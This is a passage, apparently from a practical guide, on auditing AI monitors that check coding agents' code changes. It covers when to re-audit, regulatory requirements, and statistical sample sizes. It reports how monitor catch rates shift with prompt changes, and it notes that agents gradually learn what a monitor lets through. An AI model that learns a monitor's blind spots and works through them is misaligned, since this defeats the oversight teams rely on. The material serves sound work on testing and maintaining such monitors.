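The code sets no minimum number of test environments and doesn't require a prediction interval, so a company could meet the documentation examples with a careful description of one codebase. The experts who drafted it also expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models, a group that doesn't include a bank installing a monitor on its own codebase.

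The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more practical advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which nine countries and the EU produced for outside evaluators. The document recommends using diverse test items, because items with shared quirks support narrower conclusions, and checking AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to improve such graders. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and leaves most questions about agents to other guidance, but this advice applies to monitors with little change.

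### When to audit again

A local audit describes one monitor on one codebase at one time. Several kinds of change can make it out of date, and they don't all require the same amount of work:

| What changed | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| The monitor's model, instructions, threshold or access to context | Run the new version on the stored audit items |
| The organization's policy on what counts as harmful | Relabel the stored items, including those once judged sound, and rerun the monitor if it reads the policy |
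| The coding agent, programming language, framework or type of work | Label a new sample |
| A serious miss, or a large change in the share of items flagged | Find the cause, then label a new sample unless the cause is clearly isolated |

The first kind takes little work to check because the labels describe the code, not the monitor. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole setup whenever the underlying model changes, even if the instructions stay the same. Small changes meant as improvements need checking too. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several monitors, GPT-4.1's catch rate at a 5% false alarm rate rose from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%.

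Stored items are no longer a good test if the team also uses them to choose the new instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test only, as a starting point. A quarter of 30 defects is seven or eight, and catching all eight supports a catch rate of only about 69%. A team that expects to adjust its monitor therefore needs more defects than a single audit does.

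The European code similarly requires companies that have to justify their safety measures to update their reports when a model's abilities or uses change materially, after serious incidents and near misses, and when something undermines the external validity of earlier tests. For their most capable models, companies must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing about the model has changed.

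A regular schedule makes sense for monitors too, because some changes happen without any obvious event. Developers and agents gradually learn what the monitor lets through, and a codebase can move to a new framework one module at a time. A team could read 100 randomly chosen unflagged changes every week. At the miss rate in the two-by-two table, the team would find about one missed defect a month, so it would need most of a year to notice if misses had doubled.
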